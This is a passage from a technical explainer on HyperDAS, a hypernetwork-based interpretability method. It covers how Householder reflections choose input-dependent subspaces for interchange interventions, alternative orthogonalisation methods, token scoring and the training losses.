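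The country directions for different inputs probably differ by less than a right angle. Suppose two states differ by $\delta$ along the true country direction, and a rank-1 swap uses a direction at an angle $\theta$ to it. The swap then transfers $\delta\cos^2\theta$ along the country direction and adds a change of $\delta\sin\theta\cos\theta$ at right angles to it. If two inputs have country directions 60 degrees apart, a direction halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. Swapping along it transfers 75% of the difference, which may or may not be enough to change the answer, and adds a change at right angles equal to 43% of the difference. Swapping the plane that contains both directions transfers the full difference for either input, but it also transfers any other differences between the states that lie in that plane.

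A fixed subspace needs more dimensions as the number of separate cases it covers grows. Sakata and colleagues used rank 160 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is 3.9% of its 4096 dimensions. If their five domains had completely separate subspaces of that size, a fixed subspace containing them all would need 800 dimensions, or 19.5%. But the rank-4 subspace that Steele and colleagues found is already such a small part of the hidden state that shrinking it further would gain little.

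Choosing a subspace for each pair of prompts has a limit of its own, because the swap uses the same $R$ to read from the counterfactual state and to write to the base state. In the imaginary model, using Lagos as the counterfactual for Vienna would copy Lagos's language onto the axis where Vienna's country belongs. The edit would need one matrix for each prompt,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R_b^\top (R_c h' - R_b h),$$

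with $R_c$ reading the country of Lagos and $R_b$ writing it where the model expects Vienna's. HyperDAS computes a single $R$ for each pair, so it can adapt to directions that vary between pairs, but not to a difference between the two prompts within a pair.

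## How does a Householder reflection turn one subspace into another?

A selector that chooses a subspace for each input has to produce a matrix $R$ with orthonormal rows, because the swap formula is correct only for such a matrix. At rank $k = 128$ in a hidden state of $d = 4096$ dimensions, the 524,288 entries of $R$ have to satisfy 8,256 equations, one requiring each row to have length 1 and one requiring each pair of rows to be perpendicular. The raw outputs of a neural network will almost never satisfy them.

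HyperDAS learns one matrix $R'$ with orthonormal rows, which it uses as the starting point for every input. For each input, a network outputs a vector $v$ of 4096 numbers, and a Householder reflection built from $v$ moves the subspace spanned by the rows of $R'$ to a new position. The reflection formula determines how far the subspace can move, regardless of which network produces $v$.

### Reflecting a vector

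The Householder reflection for a non-zero vector $v$ is the matrix

$$H = I - \frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}.$$

Applied to a vector $x$, it gives

$$Hx = x - 2\,\frac{v^\top x}{v^\top v}\,v.$$

The fraction times $v$ is the component of $x$ along $v$. Subtracting it once would project $x$ onto the hyperplane perpendicular to $v$, so subtracting it twice moves $x$ to its mirror image on the other side. Vectors in the hyperplane do not change, and $v$ becomes $-v$. For example, if $v = (1,0,1)$ and $x = (1,0,0)$, then $v^\top x = 1$ and $v^\top v = 2$, so $Hx = (1,0,0) - (1,0,1) = (0,0,-1)$.

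A mirror preserves lengths and angles, and the algebra confirms it. Let $P = vv^\top/(v^\top v)$, so that $H = I - 2P$. The matrix $P$ is symmetric, and $P^2 = P$ because the middle factor $v^\top v$ cancels. Therefore

$$H^\top H = (I - 2P)^2 = I - 4P + 4P^2 = I,$$

which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix. Since $H$ is symmetric, the same line shows that $H^2 = I$: reflecting twice in the same mirror restores the original vector.

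### Reflecting a subspace

HyperDAS computes $R = R'H$, which reflects each row of $R'$. The new rows are still orthonormal, because

$$RR^\top = R'HH^\top R'^\top = R'R'^\top = I.$$

Sun and colleagues describe $R'$ as having orthogonal columns, but their formulas require orthonormal rows. They multiply $R'$ by $H$ on the right and apply $R$ to a hidden state of length $d$, so the matrix must have $k$ rows and $d$ columns. A matrix with 128 rows can't have 4096 orthonormal columns, because a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 mutually orthogonal directions.

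A program never has to build the $d \times d$ matrix $H$. Multiplying out the product gives

$$R = R' - \frac{2\,(R'v)\,v^\top}{v^\top v}.$$

Here $R'v$ is a list of $k$ numbers that measure how far each row of $R'$ points along $v$. The program subtracts the matching multiple of $v$ from each row. At $k = 128$ and $d = 4096$, this takes about 2 million additions and multiplications. Building $H$ and multiplying $R'$ by it would take over 4 billion.

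Take the earlier three-dimensional example, with $h = (1,2,3)$, $h' = (5,6,7)$ and $R'$ spanning the first two axes. The fixed subspace gave the edited state $(5,6,3)$. Now let the network output $v = (1,0,1)$. Then $R'v = (1,0)$, so the first row changes and the second doesn't:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The reflection has turned the plane spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$ into the plane spanned by $e_3$ and $e_2$. The coordinates are now $Rh = (-3, 2)$ and $Rh' = (-7, 6)$. Their difference, $Rh' - Rh = (-4, 4)$, maps back to $(0,4,4)$ in three dimensions, and adding this to $h$ gives the edited state $(1,6,7)$. The minus sign in the first row of $R$ has no effect because the swap uses that row twice, once to compute the coordinates and once to map the difference back, so the signs cancel.

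### Length, sign and the zero vector

Multiplying $v$ by any non-zero number, including $-1$, leaves $H$ unchanged, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. $H$ therefore depends only on the line along which $v$ points, so 4096 outputs provide 4095 degrees of freedom.

At $v = 0$ the formula divides zero by zero, and no value assigned there would make it continuous. If $v$ shrinks towards zero along $e_1$, the reflection always flips the first axis, but if $v$ shrinks along $e_2$, it always flips the second. When $v$ is very short, a tiny change in the network's output can therefore change the subspace substantially.

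Software sometimes substitutes the identity matrix when $v$ is close to zero. *Temporal Sheaf Neural Networks with Dynamic Orthogonal Transport* (2026), which uses reflections to build orthogonal maps for the nodes of a changing graph, does this when the vector is shorter than $10^{-6}$, though its vectors never get that short in training. The substitution creates a jump, because every reflection differs from the identity by $2P$, a matrix of constant norm. For the same reason, *Derivatives of the full QR factorisation* (2024) excludes reflections that have been replaced by the identity from its derivative formulas.

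When the reflection vectors are the trained parameters, plain gradient descent keeps them from shrinking to zero. Stretching $v$ doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to $v$, and a step in that direction can only make $v$ longer. Likhosherstov, Davis and colleagues (2020) prove in *CWY Parametrization* that stochastic gradient descent on these vectors, started from non-zero values and with suitably shrinking steps, stays well defined and brings the gradients towards zero. This guarantee doesn't cover HyperDAS, because its optimiser changes the weights of the network that outputs $v$, and those changes can shorten $v$. An output of exactly zero is still very unlikely.

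### How far one reflection can move a subspace

The reflection maps the old subspace $S'$ to the new subspace $S$. Any direction in $S'$ at right angles to $v$ lies in the mirror, so the reflection leaves it unchanged. Requiring a right angle to one vector removes at most one dimension, so $S$ keeps at least $k - 1$ of the $k$ dimensions of $S'$.

To see what happens to the remaining dimension, scale $v$ to length 1 and let $t$ be its angle with $S'$. Then

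$$v = \cos t\; a + \sin t\; b,$$

where $a$ is a unit vector inside $S'$ and $b$ is a unit vector at right angles to all of $S'$. The directions of $S'$ at right angles to $a$ are also at right angles to $v$, so they don't move. The direction $a$ goes to

$$Ha = a - 2\cos t\; v = -(\cos 2t\; a + \sin 2t\; b).$$

The line along $a$ turns towards $b$ by an angle whose sine is $|\sin 2t|$. At $t = 0°$, $v$ lies in the subspace and the reflection maps the subspace onto itself. At $t = 90°$, $v$ is at right angles to the subspace and the reflection leaves every direction in it unchanged. The change is greatest at $t = 45°$, where $b$ replaces $a$ completely, as in the example with $v = (1,0,1)$, which is at 45° to the plane of the first two axes.

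Other directions of $v$ turn the subspace part of the way. With $v = (2,0,1)$, the first row of $R$ becomes $-(3,0,4)/5$, so $e_1$ has turned by about 53 degrees towards $e_3$. Editing $(1,2,3)$ towards $(5,6,7)$ then gives $(4.36, 6, 7.48)$. Because $v$ varies continuously, the network can move the subspace gradually, and gradient descent can adjust it.

One reflection can reach every subspace that shares at least $k - 1$ dimensions with $S'$. Setting $t = \varphi/2$ turns $a$ by an angle $\varphi$ towards some $b$. Two reflections produce each new subspace, because adding 90 degrees to $t$ adds 180 to $2t$ and leaves the line unchanged. For example, the reflection vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ are at right angles, but both turn the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$ into the plane of $e_3$ and $e_2$. A low cosine similarity between two reflection vectors therefore does not prove that the subspaces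 differ. Comparing the projections $R^\top R$ avoids this problem.

### The count at 4096 dimensions

HyperDAS uses $d = 4096$ and $k = 128$. If two inputs have reflection vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, both reflections leave unchanged the directions in $S'$ that are orthogonal to both vectors. These directions span at least $128 - 2 = 126$ dimensions, so the subspaces for any two inputs share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. This is true even when a single trained HyperDAS produces the subspaces for two different concepts, such as "country" and "language", which matters when interpreting its benchmark scores.

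The overlap can shrink as more inputs are included. The subspaces for ten inputs share at least 118 dimensions, but those for 128 inputs may have no direction in common if the inputs' vectors vary enough.

A randomly chosen $v$ turns the remaining direction by only about 20 degrees, and the other 127 directions don't move. This is because the squared cosine of the angle $t$ between $v$ and $S'$ is on average $k/d = 1/32$, which puts $t$ near 80 degrees. At rank 2048, half the dimension of the hidden state, $t$ would be about 45 degrees for a random $v$, and the turn would be close to 90. A trained network can output vectors that are far from random.

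The family of subspaces within reach of one reflection has $d - 1 = 4095$ parameters, one for each useful number in $v$. To count the parameters of all 128-dimensional subspaces, start with the matrices that have orthonormal rows. These form a family with $kd - k(k+1)/2$ parameters, a standard count that *Random fields representations for stochastic elliptic boundary value problems* (2013) also uses, which here comes to 516,032. Rotating the rows within their own subspace changes the matrix but not the subspace, and such rotations account for $k(k-1)/2 = 8128$ parameters. Subtracting them leaves

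$$k(d-k) = 128 \times 3968 = 507{,}904.$$

One reflection therefore has less than 1% of the freedom of a selector that could output any subspace of the same rank.

### What one reflection can do to a single edit

These counts make the reflection look like a small adjustment. For a single pair of prompts, however, it can completely change the edit.

Let $\delta = h' - h$ be the difference between the two hidden states. The swap adds to $h$ the part of $\delta$ that lies in the chosen subspace. For any vector $w$ of the same length as $\delta$, the reflection with $v = \delta - w$ sends $\delta$ to $w$ and $w$ to $\delta$. If $w$ lies in $S'$, the new subspace contains $\delta$, so the swap copies the whole counterfactual state. If $w$ is orthogonal to $S'$, the new subspace is orthogonal to $\delta$, so the swap leaves $h$ unchanged.

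Suppose $h = (1,2,3)$ and $h' = (3,3,5)$, so $\delta = (2,1,2)$, which has length 3, and let $R'$ again span the first two axes. Patching in the fixed subspace gives the edited state $(3,3,3)$. Choosing $w = (3,0,0)$ gives $v = (-1,1,2)$, and the edited state is $(3,3,5)$, which is $h'$, the same as patching the whole state. Choosing $w = (0,0,3)$ gives $v = (2,1,-1)$, and the edited state is $(1,2,3)$, which is $h$, the same as no edit.

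One reflection can also produce any edit between these extremes. Suppose some subspace of rank $k$, however far from $S'$, produces the edit $e$ for this pair. Then $e$ is at right angles to the part left behind, $\delta - e$. We can build another subspace of rank $k$ from $k - 1$ dimensions of $S'$ that are at right angles to $\delta - e$, plus the direction $e$. (If $e$ is zero or already lies in those dimensions, we instead add any new direction at right angles to $\delta - e$.) This subspace transfers exactly $e$, and one reflection reaches it because it shares $k - 1$ dimensions with $S'$.

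For a single pair, then, neither the rank nor the 127 retained dimensions restrict the edit more than the choice of a linear subspace already does. They restrict it further when the same $v$ has to work for several pairs, or when the selector lacks the information to fit $v$ to the pair. The HyperDAS network reads hidden states from both prompts, so it has some of that information. Experiments are needed to show whether it learns to use this information to fit $v$ to the pair.

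### Several reflections

A network could output $m$ vectors instead of one and compute $R = R'H_1H_2\cdots H_m$. Any direction in $S'$ that is orthogonal to all $m$ vectors stays the same, so at most $m$ of the $k$ dimensions of $S'$ change.

With $k$ reflections, the network can reach every subspace of rank $k$. Any two such subspaces have matched orthonormal bases $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and $c_1, \dots, c_k$, in which each $a_i$ is at right angles to every $c_j$ except possibly its own partner $c_i$. The reflection with $v_i = a_i - c_i$ exchanges $a_i$ and $c_i$ and leaves the other pairs unchanged, because they are at right angles to $v_i$. Reflecting once for each pair that differs therefore turns one subspace into the other in at most $k$ reflections. If the two subspaces share no direction, all $k$ are necessary, since fewer would leave some direction in $S'$ unchanged.

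Likhosherstov and colleagues prove that, when $k < d$, any $d \times k$ matrix with orthonormal columns can be written as a product of $k$ reflections, cut down to $k$ columns. The reflections can therefore set the basis as well as the subspace.

Between one reflection and $k$, the reachable family grows steadily. Choosing which $k - m$ dimensions of $S'$ to keep takes $m(k-m)$ parameters, and choosing $m$ new directions takes $m(d-k)$, for a total of $m(d-m)$. At $d = 4096$ and $k = 128$:

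| Reflections | Numbers the network outputs | Dimensions kept from $R'$, at least | Dimensions any two inputs share, at least | Parameters of the reachable family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 127 | 126 | 4,095 |
| 8 | 32,768 | 120 | 112 | 32,704 |
| 32 | 131,072 | 96 | 64 | 130,048 |
| 64 | 262,144 | 64 | 0 | 258,048 |
| 128 | 524,288 | 0 | 0 | 507,904 |

A pair of reflections can also come close to the identity, which a single reflection can't. Reflecting in two mirrors at an angle of $\theta/2$ rotates the plane that contains both reflection vectors by $\theta$, and $\theta$ can be as small as we like. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) uses this to explain how a type of recurrent layer can rotate its memory. One reflection comes from the layer's key vector $(\cos\frac{\theta}{2}, \sin\frac{\theta}{2})$, and the other from a negative multiplier on the first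 axis.

Computing many reflections one after another is slow on graphics cards, which do best with large operations in parallel. Likhosherstov and colleagues use an older identity, the compact WY transform, to combine them:

$$H_1 H_2 \cdots H_m = I - U S^{-1} U^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ are the reflection vectors scaled to length 1. The small matrix $S$ has $\frac{1}{2}$ on its diagonal, the products between the vectors above the diagonal, and zeros below it. For two unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ with $c = u_1^\top u_2$, the formula gives

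$$H_1H_2 = I - 2u_1u_1^\top - 2u_2u_2^\top + 4c\,u_1u_2^\top,$$

where the last term corrects for the vectors not being at right angles. Likhosherstov and colleagues measured a 20-fold speedup over sequential reflections. *What if Neural Networks had SVDs?* (Mathiasen, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) splits a long product into groups, combines each group in parallel with a similar identity, and runs up to 27 times faster than the sequential method. So speed alone would not rule out several reflections per input.

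### Other ways to output an orthonormal basis

The most direct alternative is to let the network output $k$ arbitrary vectors and then make them orthonormal with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. Gram–Schmidt goes through the vectors in order, subtracts from each its components along the earlier ones, and scales the remainder to length 1. In the earlier example, the rows were $e_1$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so it subtracts $e_1/\sqrt{2}$ from the second row and rescales the remainder to $e_2$. The swap then gives the correct $(5,6,3)$ instead of $(9,6,3)$.

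QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as an orthonormal matrix times a triangular one, achieves the same thing. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library for orthogonal layers, computes it by Gram–Schmidt and fixes the signs so that the factorisation is unique. This approach can produce every subspace, and the result varies smoothly as long as the vectors are linearly independent. But if two vectors nearly coincide, little of the second remains after Gram–Schmidt subtracts its component along the first, and a small change in the output can change the resulting direction a lot.

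Two other methods convert a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, meaning one with $A^\top = -A$, into a rotation. The matrix exponential is $\exp(A) = I + A + \frac{1}{2}A^2 + \cdots$, and the Cayley transform is $(I + \frac{1}{2}A)(I - \frac{1}{2}A)^{-1}$. Applying the rotation to $R'$ gives the new basis. Both maps are smooth for every such $A$.

The matrix exponential and the Cayley transform differ in which rotations they can produce. In two dimensions, if the skew-symmetric matrix $A$ has $-s$ and $s$ off the diagonal, the exponential rotates the plane by $s$ radians and the Cayley transform rotates it by $2\arctan(s/2)$. With the Cayley transform, a quarter turn needs $s = 2$, a 170-degree turn needs $s$ of about 23, and no finite $s$ gives a half turn. In general, Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019) explain in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* that the Cayley weights grow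 without bound if the best matrix has an eigenvalue of $-1$, whereas the exponential can produce every rotation.

This gap matters only to someone who needs a particular matrix rather than just a subspace. With the matched bases above, rotating each $a_i$ onto the line of $c_i$ takes at most a quarter turn, so the Cayley transform can reach every subspace. Since rotations are enough, it also doesn't matter that neither method produces reflections.

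The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. A skew-symmetric matrix of size 4096 has 8,386,560 free entries that the network must output, and inverting a matrix of that size takes about 69 billion operations. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio could treat the time spent on the exponential as negligible because a recurrent network computes it once and reuses it for the whole batch of examples. An input-dependent subspace needs a different matrix for each input, so the result can't be reused across the batch.

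Some versions need less computation. *Orthogonium* includes a Cayley transform for rectangular matrices that inverts only a $k \times k$ matrix. *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) replaces the inverse with the first few terms of a series. The approximation holds only while the skew-symmetric matrix is small, so the method periodically resets it to zero during training. A selector couldn't easily do that, because it may need a large rotation for some inputs. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) also considers Björck orthogonalisation, which moves an arbitrary matrix step by step towards the nearest orthogonal one. This method can produce every orthogonal matrix but is exact only in the limit.

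| Method | Numbers output per input | Approximate operations | Subspaces it can reach | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reflection of $R'$ | 4,096 | 2 million | those sharing 127 dimensions with $R'$ | $v = 0$ |
| 128 reflections, combined | 524,288 | 270 million | all | any vector equal to 0 |
| Gram–Schmidt or QR | 524,288 | 130 million | all | linearly dependent vectors |
| Cayley transform, full size | 8,386,560 | 69 billion or more | all | nowhere, but half turns need infinite entries |
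| Matrix exponential, full size | 8,386,560 | over 100 billion | all | nowhere |

The entries for combined reflections, QR and the matrix inverse use Likhosherstov and colleagues' operation counts with the sizes from HyperDAS.

When the subspace depends on the input, the number of outputs may matter more than the arithmetic. A plain linear layer that maps a 4096-number encoding to $v$ has about 17 million weights. A layer that maps that encoding to 128 separate vectors has 2.1 billion, more than a quarter as many as the 8-billion-parameter model under study.

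Experience with trained weights doesn't settle which method would learn best here. According to the documentation for *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, the exponential and Cayley maps often converge faster than reflections but are slower to compute for very thin or very wide matrices. Reflections are the function's default for real matrices that aren't square. However, its reflection option uses a full product of reflections, so the comparison doesn't cover the single reflection in HyperDAS. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses the exponential for its orthogonal matrices, but they are trained parameters rather than outputs of a network.

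### From solving equations to reflecting anew for each input

Alston Householder used these reflections in 1958 to solve systems of linear equations. He chose $v$ so that the reflection would send a column of a matrix onto an axis, making all but one of the column's entries zero. For example, $v = (3,4) - (5,0) = (-2,4)$ gives the reflection that sends $(3,4)$ to $(5,0)$. Repeating this column by column makes the matrix triangular, so the system is easy to solve. The product of these reflections is the orthonormal factor of a QR factorisation.

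Researchers first used reflections in neural networks to address a problem with recurrent networks, which multiply their hidden state by the same matrix at every time step. If the matrix stretches the state by 1% along some direction each time, the component along that direction grows about 21,000-fold after 1,000 steps, and gradients can explode in the same way. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it preserves length. An earlier design, the unitary recurrent network, built its matrix as a product of reflections and several other factors, but it couldn't represent every unitary matrix (the complex-number counterpart of an orthogonal one) when the hidden state had more than seven dimensions.

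In *Efficient Orthogonal Parametrisation of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Householder Reflections*, Mhammedi, Hellicar and colleagues (2016) built the matrix from reflections instead. More reflections allow a wider range of matrices but take longer to compute. Likhosherstov and colleagues later varied the number of reflections in a Spanish–English translation model with 1024 hidden dimensions. The version with 128 reflections had a lower test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the version with all 1024 (1.41 against 1.47), and trained in 198 minutes instead of 1,111. But the versions with 64, 256 and 512 reflections had higher perplexity than both, so using fewer reflections didn't consistently improve the results.

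In these recurrent networks, the reflection vectors are weights, fixed for every input after training. In *Improving Variational Auto-Encoders using Householder Flow*, Tomczak and Welling (2016) had a network output the vectors for each input. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that maps an image to a probability distribution over short codes, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from a code drawn from that distribution. The distribution is usually a bell curve with a separate width along each axis and no correlations, so its contours are ellipsoids lined up with the axes, while those of the true distribution may be tilted.

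Tomczak and Welling tilt the encoder's distribution by reflecting the code sampled from it. The encoder outputs the means, the standard deviations and a first reflection vector, and a linear layer computes each further vector from the one before. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of variances, a reflection $H$ changes the covariance from $D$ to $HDH^\top$, so the code's coordinates can be correlated. Because a reflection preserves volume, the training objective needs no correction term.

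They tested the method on handwritten digits with codes of 40 numbers, scoring each model by a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the test images, where higher is better. The bound was −93.89 without reflections, −87.77 with one and −87.68 with ten, so the first reflection gave nearly all the gain. On patches of bone-marrow images, the average bound also rose with one reflection and again with ten, but the differences were smaller than the spread between runs of the model without reflections.

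The digit result is encouraging for HyperDAS, since a single reflection per input made a clear difference. But Tomczak and Welling trained the encoder and decoder together with the reflections, so training could adapt the codes to what one reflection can do. In HyperDAS, only $R'$ and the network that outputs $v$ can adapt. The language model is frozen, and its concepts may lie in subspaces that no single reflection of $R'$ can produce.

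## How does a hypernetwork choose the subspace for an input?

HyperDAS computes the reflection vector $v$ with a second transformer. This transformer is called a hypernetwork because its output serves as parameters of another computation, here the edit. The hypernetwork also selects the tokens to edit, whereas in DAS the researcher chooses them.

HyperDAS runs the target model three times for each edit, instead of the usual two. It first runs the model normally, once on "Vienna is in" and once on "I love Paris", and stores the hidden states from every layer. The hypernetwork combines these with a written description of the concept, "the country a city is in", to select the tokens and the subspace. The target model then runs on "Vienna is in" again with the edit applied in one layer.

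### From a description to a concept encoding

HyperDAS splits the description into tokens and represents each one by its embedding from the target model. The embeddings pass through eight decoder blocks, which resemble the layers of a language model but have two extra attention steps.

In an attention step, each position computes a query vector, and each position it can read from supplies a key vector and a value vector. The dot products of the query with the keys determine how much of each value the position takes in. In ordinary self-attention, all of these vectors come from the same text. In cross-attention, the queries come from one text and the keys and values from another. If $e$ stands for the description's vectors, and $h$ and $h'$ for the stored states of the base and counterfactual runs, the attention steps in a block are

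$$e \;\to\; \text{Attn}(e,\, e) \;\to\; \text{Attn}_{\text{base}}(e,\, h) \;\to\; \text{Attn}_{\text{counterfactual}}(e,\, h').$$

The first argument supplies the queries and the second supplies the keys and values. Each step updates $e$ before the next one uses it. Each block also has a feed-forward layer, as in any transformer.

Every block of the hypernetwork can read from every layer of the target model. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so the three tokens of "I love Paris" supply 96 hidden states. A hypernetwork that chooses an edit in layer 15 can use what the target model computes about Paris in layer 30. An attention mask hides the part of the base prompt that begins where the queried attribute is mentioned, so that the hypernetwork can't use it as a shortcut.

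After the eighth block, HyperDAS keeps only the vector at the last token of the description. In a decoder, each token normally attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can use the whole description. This 4096-dimensional vector is the concept encoding $q$, which HyperDAS uses to choose both the tokens and the subspace.

Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork from scratch. They also tried initializing all of it except the cross-attention and token-scoring parts with Llama3-8B's weights, but the training loss on the city data was about the same.

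### Scoring pairs of tokens

The hypernetwork next has to find where the country of Vienna sits in the base prompt and where the country of Paris sits in the counterfactual prompt. It scores every pair of a base token and a counterfactual token, using their hidden states in the layer of the edit. Let $h_b$ be the state at base token $b$ and $h'_c$ the state at counterfactual token $c$. A learned linear map $F$ compresses the two states, 8192 numbers in all, to 4096:

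$$g_{b,c} = F[h_b;\, h'_c].$$

Each base token also has a "no intervention" option, for which $g$ is just $h_b$. The score compares $g$ with the concept encoding through $M = 32$ attention heads, each with its own learned matrices $Q_i$ and $K_i$:

$$s_{b,c} = \frac{1}{M\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{M} (Q_i\, q)\cdot(K_i\, g_{b,c}).$$

For each base token, a softmax turns the scores of its options into positive weights $G_{b,c}$ that add up to 1. Sun and colleagues call this a column-wise softmax. The name fits their diagrams, where each base token has a column, but not their formulas, where the base tokens are the rows.

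The weights define a mixed state for each base token, which takes the place of the counterfactual state in the edit:

$$\tilde h_b = G_{b,\text{none}}\, h_b + \sum_c G_{b,c}\, h'_c.$$

If "nna" has all its weight on "Paris", then $\tilde h_b$ is the hidden state at "Paris". If all its weight is on "no intervention", $\tilde h_b$ equals $h_b$, so the edit has no effect at that token.

In an invented example, "nna" scores 0 with "I", 0 with "love" and 4 with "Paris", and the option of not intervening scores 1. The table shows the resulting weights, along with those for "Vie", the first half of "Vienna", and "is". Each pair score is 2 lower for "Vie" than for "nna", and 5 lower for "is".

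| Base token | "I" | "love" | "Paris" | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vie" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| "nna" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| "is" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Lowering a whole row of pair scores by the same amount may look like an arbitrary simplification, but the formula allows nothing else. $F$ is linear and so is everything the formula applies to $g$ afterwards. For a given $q$, every pair score is therefore a sum of two parts,

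$$s_{b,c} = x_b + y_c,$$

where $x_b$ depends only on the base token and $y_c$ only on the counterfactual token. The softmax compares options for the same base token, so $x_b$ cancels out of any comparison between "love" and "Paris". It affects only how the counterfactual tokens as a group compare with no intervention. If "Paris" is the best match for "nna", it is also the best match for "Vie" and "is". The network can decide where to read and how strongly to write at each base token, but it can't send one counterfactual token to "Vie" and a different one to "nna".

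### Reflecting the subspace and making the edit

A small feed-forward network, separate from the decoder blocks, maps the concept encoding to the reflection vector:

$$v = \text{MLP}(q).$$

For each pair of prompts, the reflection built from $v$ turns the learned matrix $R'$ into the matrix $R$ that the edit uses. Sun and colleagues write that HyperDAS "learns" features of the hidden states in the abstract of the conference version, and that it "constructs" them in another version. Both descriptions fit, since training learns $R'$ and the reflection constructs $R$ from it.

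HyperDAS then applies the swap at every base token in the chosen layer, using the mixed state as the counterfactual value:

$$h_{b,\text{new}} = h_b + R^\top(R\,\tilde h_b - R\,h_b).$$

Every token in the prompt uses the same $R$. The network computes $v$ from $q$ alone, without using the result of the token selection, so it can't give "Vie" one subspace and "nna" another.

Because the weights for each base token add up to 1, the edit can also be written as

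$$h_{b,\text{new}} = h_b + R^\top R \sum_c G_{b,c}\,(h'_c - h_b).$$

Each weight is therefore a strength, like the $\alpha$ in the general form of the edit. With the weights in the table, the edit moves the state at "nna" 92% of the way to the state at "Paris" within the subspace, and the state at "Vie" 71% of the way. The small weights on "I" and "love" add a little of those states. If "nna" had a weight of 1 on "Paris" and the other tokens had all their weight on no intervention, the edit would be the ordinary swap at a single position.

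### What training adjusts

Llama3-8B stays frozen, as in DAS. The optimiser adjusts $R'$ and all the new parts of the hypernetwork: the decoder blocks, the map $F$, the matrices that score the pairs, and the small network that outputs $v$. At the same rank, DAS adjusts only a matrix the size of $R'$, while $F$ alone has about 33.6 million weights, 64 times as many.

Each training example has two prompts, a description of the target attribute, and a label, which follows the same rule as in MDAS. With the description "the country a city is in", the label is "France" for "Vienna is in" and "German" for "People in Vienna speak". The main loss is the cross-entropy on this label after the edit. Its gradient flows back through the remaining layers of Llama3-8B to the edit, and from there to $R'$, $v$ and the token weights.

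The MDAS loss gives all the untargeted attributes together the same weight as the targeted one. HyperDAS has a single cross-entropy term with no such weighting, so the balance between changing one attribute and sparing the others depends on how many examples of each kind the training data contains. Sun and colleagues' data differs a lot in this respect:

| Entity type | Attributes used | Examples where the answer should change | Examples where it should stay | Share that should change |
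|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 6 | 34,899 | 49,500 | 41% |
| Nobel laureate | 5 | 39,771 | 44,628 | 47% |
| Occupation | 3 | 54,444 | 29,052 | 65% |
| Physical object | 4 | 49,114 | 35,285 | 58% |
| Verb | 2 | 70,003 | 14,396 | 83% |

Unless the training procedure rebalances the examples, training a HyperDAS on verbs does much less to discourage changes to other attributes than training one on cities. Verbs are also an easier case because the data has only two verb attributes, past tense and singular form. The data covers 20 of RAVEL's 23 attributes, leaving out the definition and pronunciation of verbs and the gender bias of occupations.

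The training and test sets have no prompts in common, but they use the same attributes and many of the same entities. All 3,552 cities in RAVEL appear in the training data, and 3,374 of them also appear in the test data. The test therefore measures how well HyperDAS handles new prompts about mostly familiar entities. It doesn't show whether a new description, such as "the population of a city", would produce a useful subspace.

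### Why the token choices start soft and end hard

HyperDAS uses the mixed state to make the scores trainable. If it took only the highest-scoring pair, a small change in a score would usually leave the same pair on top, so the loss would provide no gradient for improving the scores. With soft weights, every score affects the output.

However, an edit with soft weights isn't an interchange intervention. The mixed state may be a blend of "I", "love" and "Paris" that the model would never produce at any single token. Varying the strength between tokens, such as 0.71 at one and 0.92 at another, gives the optimiser extra freedom to reach the right output. Such an edit is closer to steering, which pushes a model towards a desired output without having to show where the model represents a concept. It also doesn't identify which token carries the information about the country.

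At test time, HyperDAS sets each weight to 0 or 1. It keeps a pair of base and counterfactual tokens only if the pair's weight is the largest in both its row and its column. It does not edit base tokens left unpaired.

In the invented example, "nna" with "Paris" passes because its weight, 0.92, is the largest in both the row for "nna" and the column for "Paris". "Vie" also has its largest weight on "Paris", but that weight is smaller than the one for "nna", so "Vie" loses its edit. The best option for "is" was already no intervention. The 92% swap at "nna" therefore becomes a full swap, and the 71% swap at "Vie" disappears. If producing "France" required both edits, the output may go back to "Austria".

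Snapping can in principle leave several pairs, as long as no token appears in more than one of them. Sun and colleagues report that HyperDAS selects multiple tokens 53% of the time, whereas MDAS always uses one token in each prompt. This is hard to reconcile with their scoring formula. If every base token scores highest with the same counterfactual token, snapping can keep only one pair. Either the 53% refers to the weights before snapping, or the network they trained has a nonlinear step that the formula omits.

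### The sparsity loss

Training has to prepare the weights for snapping, or the performance will collapse when it happens. Boundless DAS has a similar problem with its soft boundaries and solves it by lowering a temperature until the weights are almost 0 or 1. HyperDAS instead adds a second loss that discourages several base tokens from sharing a counterfactual token. Let $T_c = \sum_b G_{b,c}$ be the total weight that all base tokens place on counterfactual token $c$, and let $C$ be the number of counterfactual tokens. The sparsity loss is

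$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \begin{cases} T_c & \text{if } T_c > 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } T_c \le 1.\end{cases}$$

In the example, the weights on "Paris" total $0.71 + 0.92 + 0.12 = 1.75$, and the totals for "I" and "love" are far below 1. The loss is $1.75/3$, or about 0.58. Its gradient pushes all three weights on "Paris" down, while the cross-entropy loss counteracts this most strongly where the edit matters most for the answer. If "nna" matters most, "Vie" and "is" should shift towards no intervention until the total drops to 1, when the penalty disappears.

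The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RAVEL}} + \lambda L_{\text{sparse}},$$

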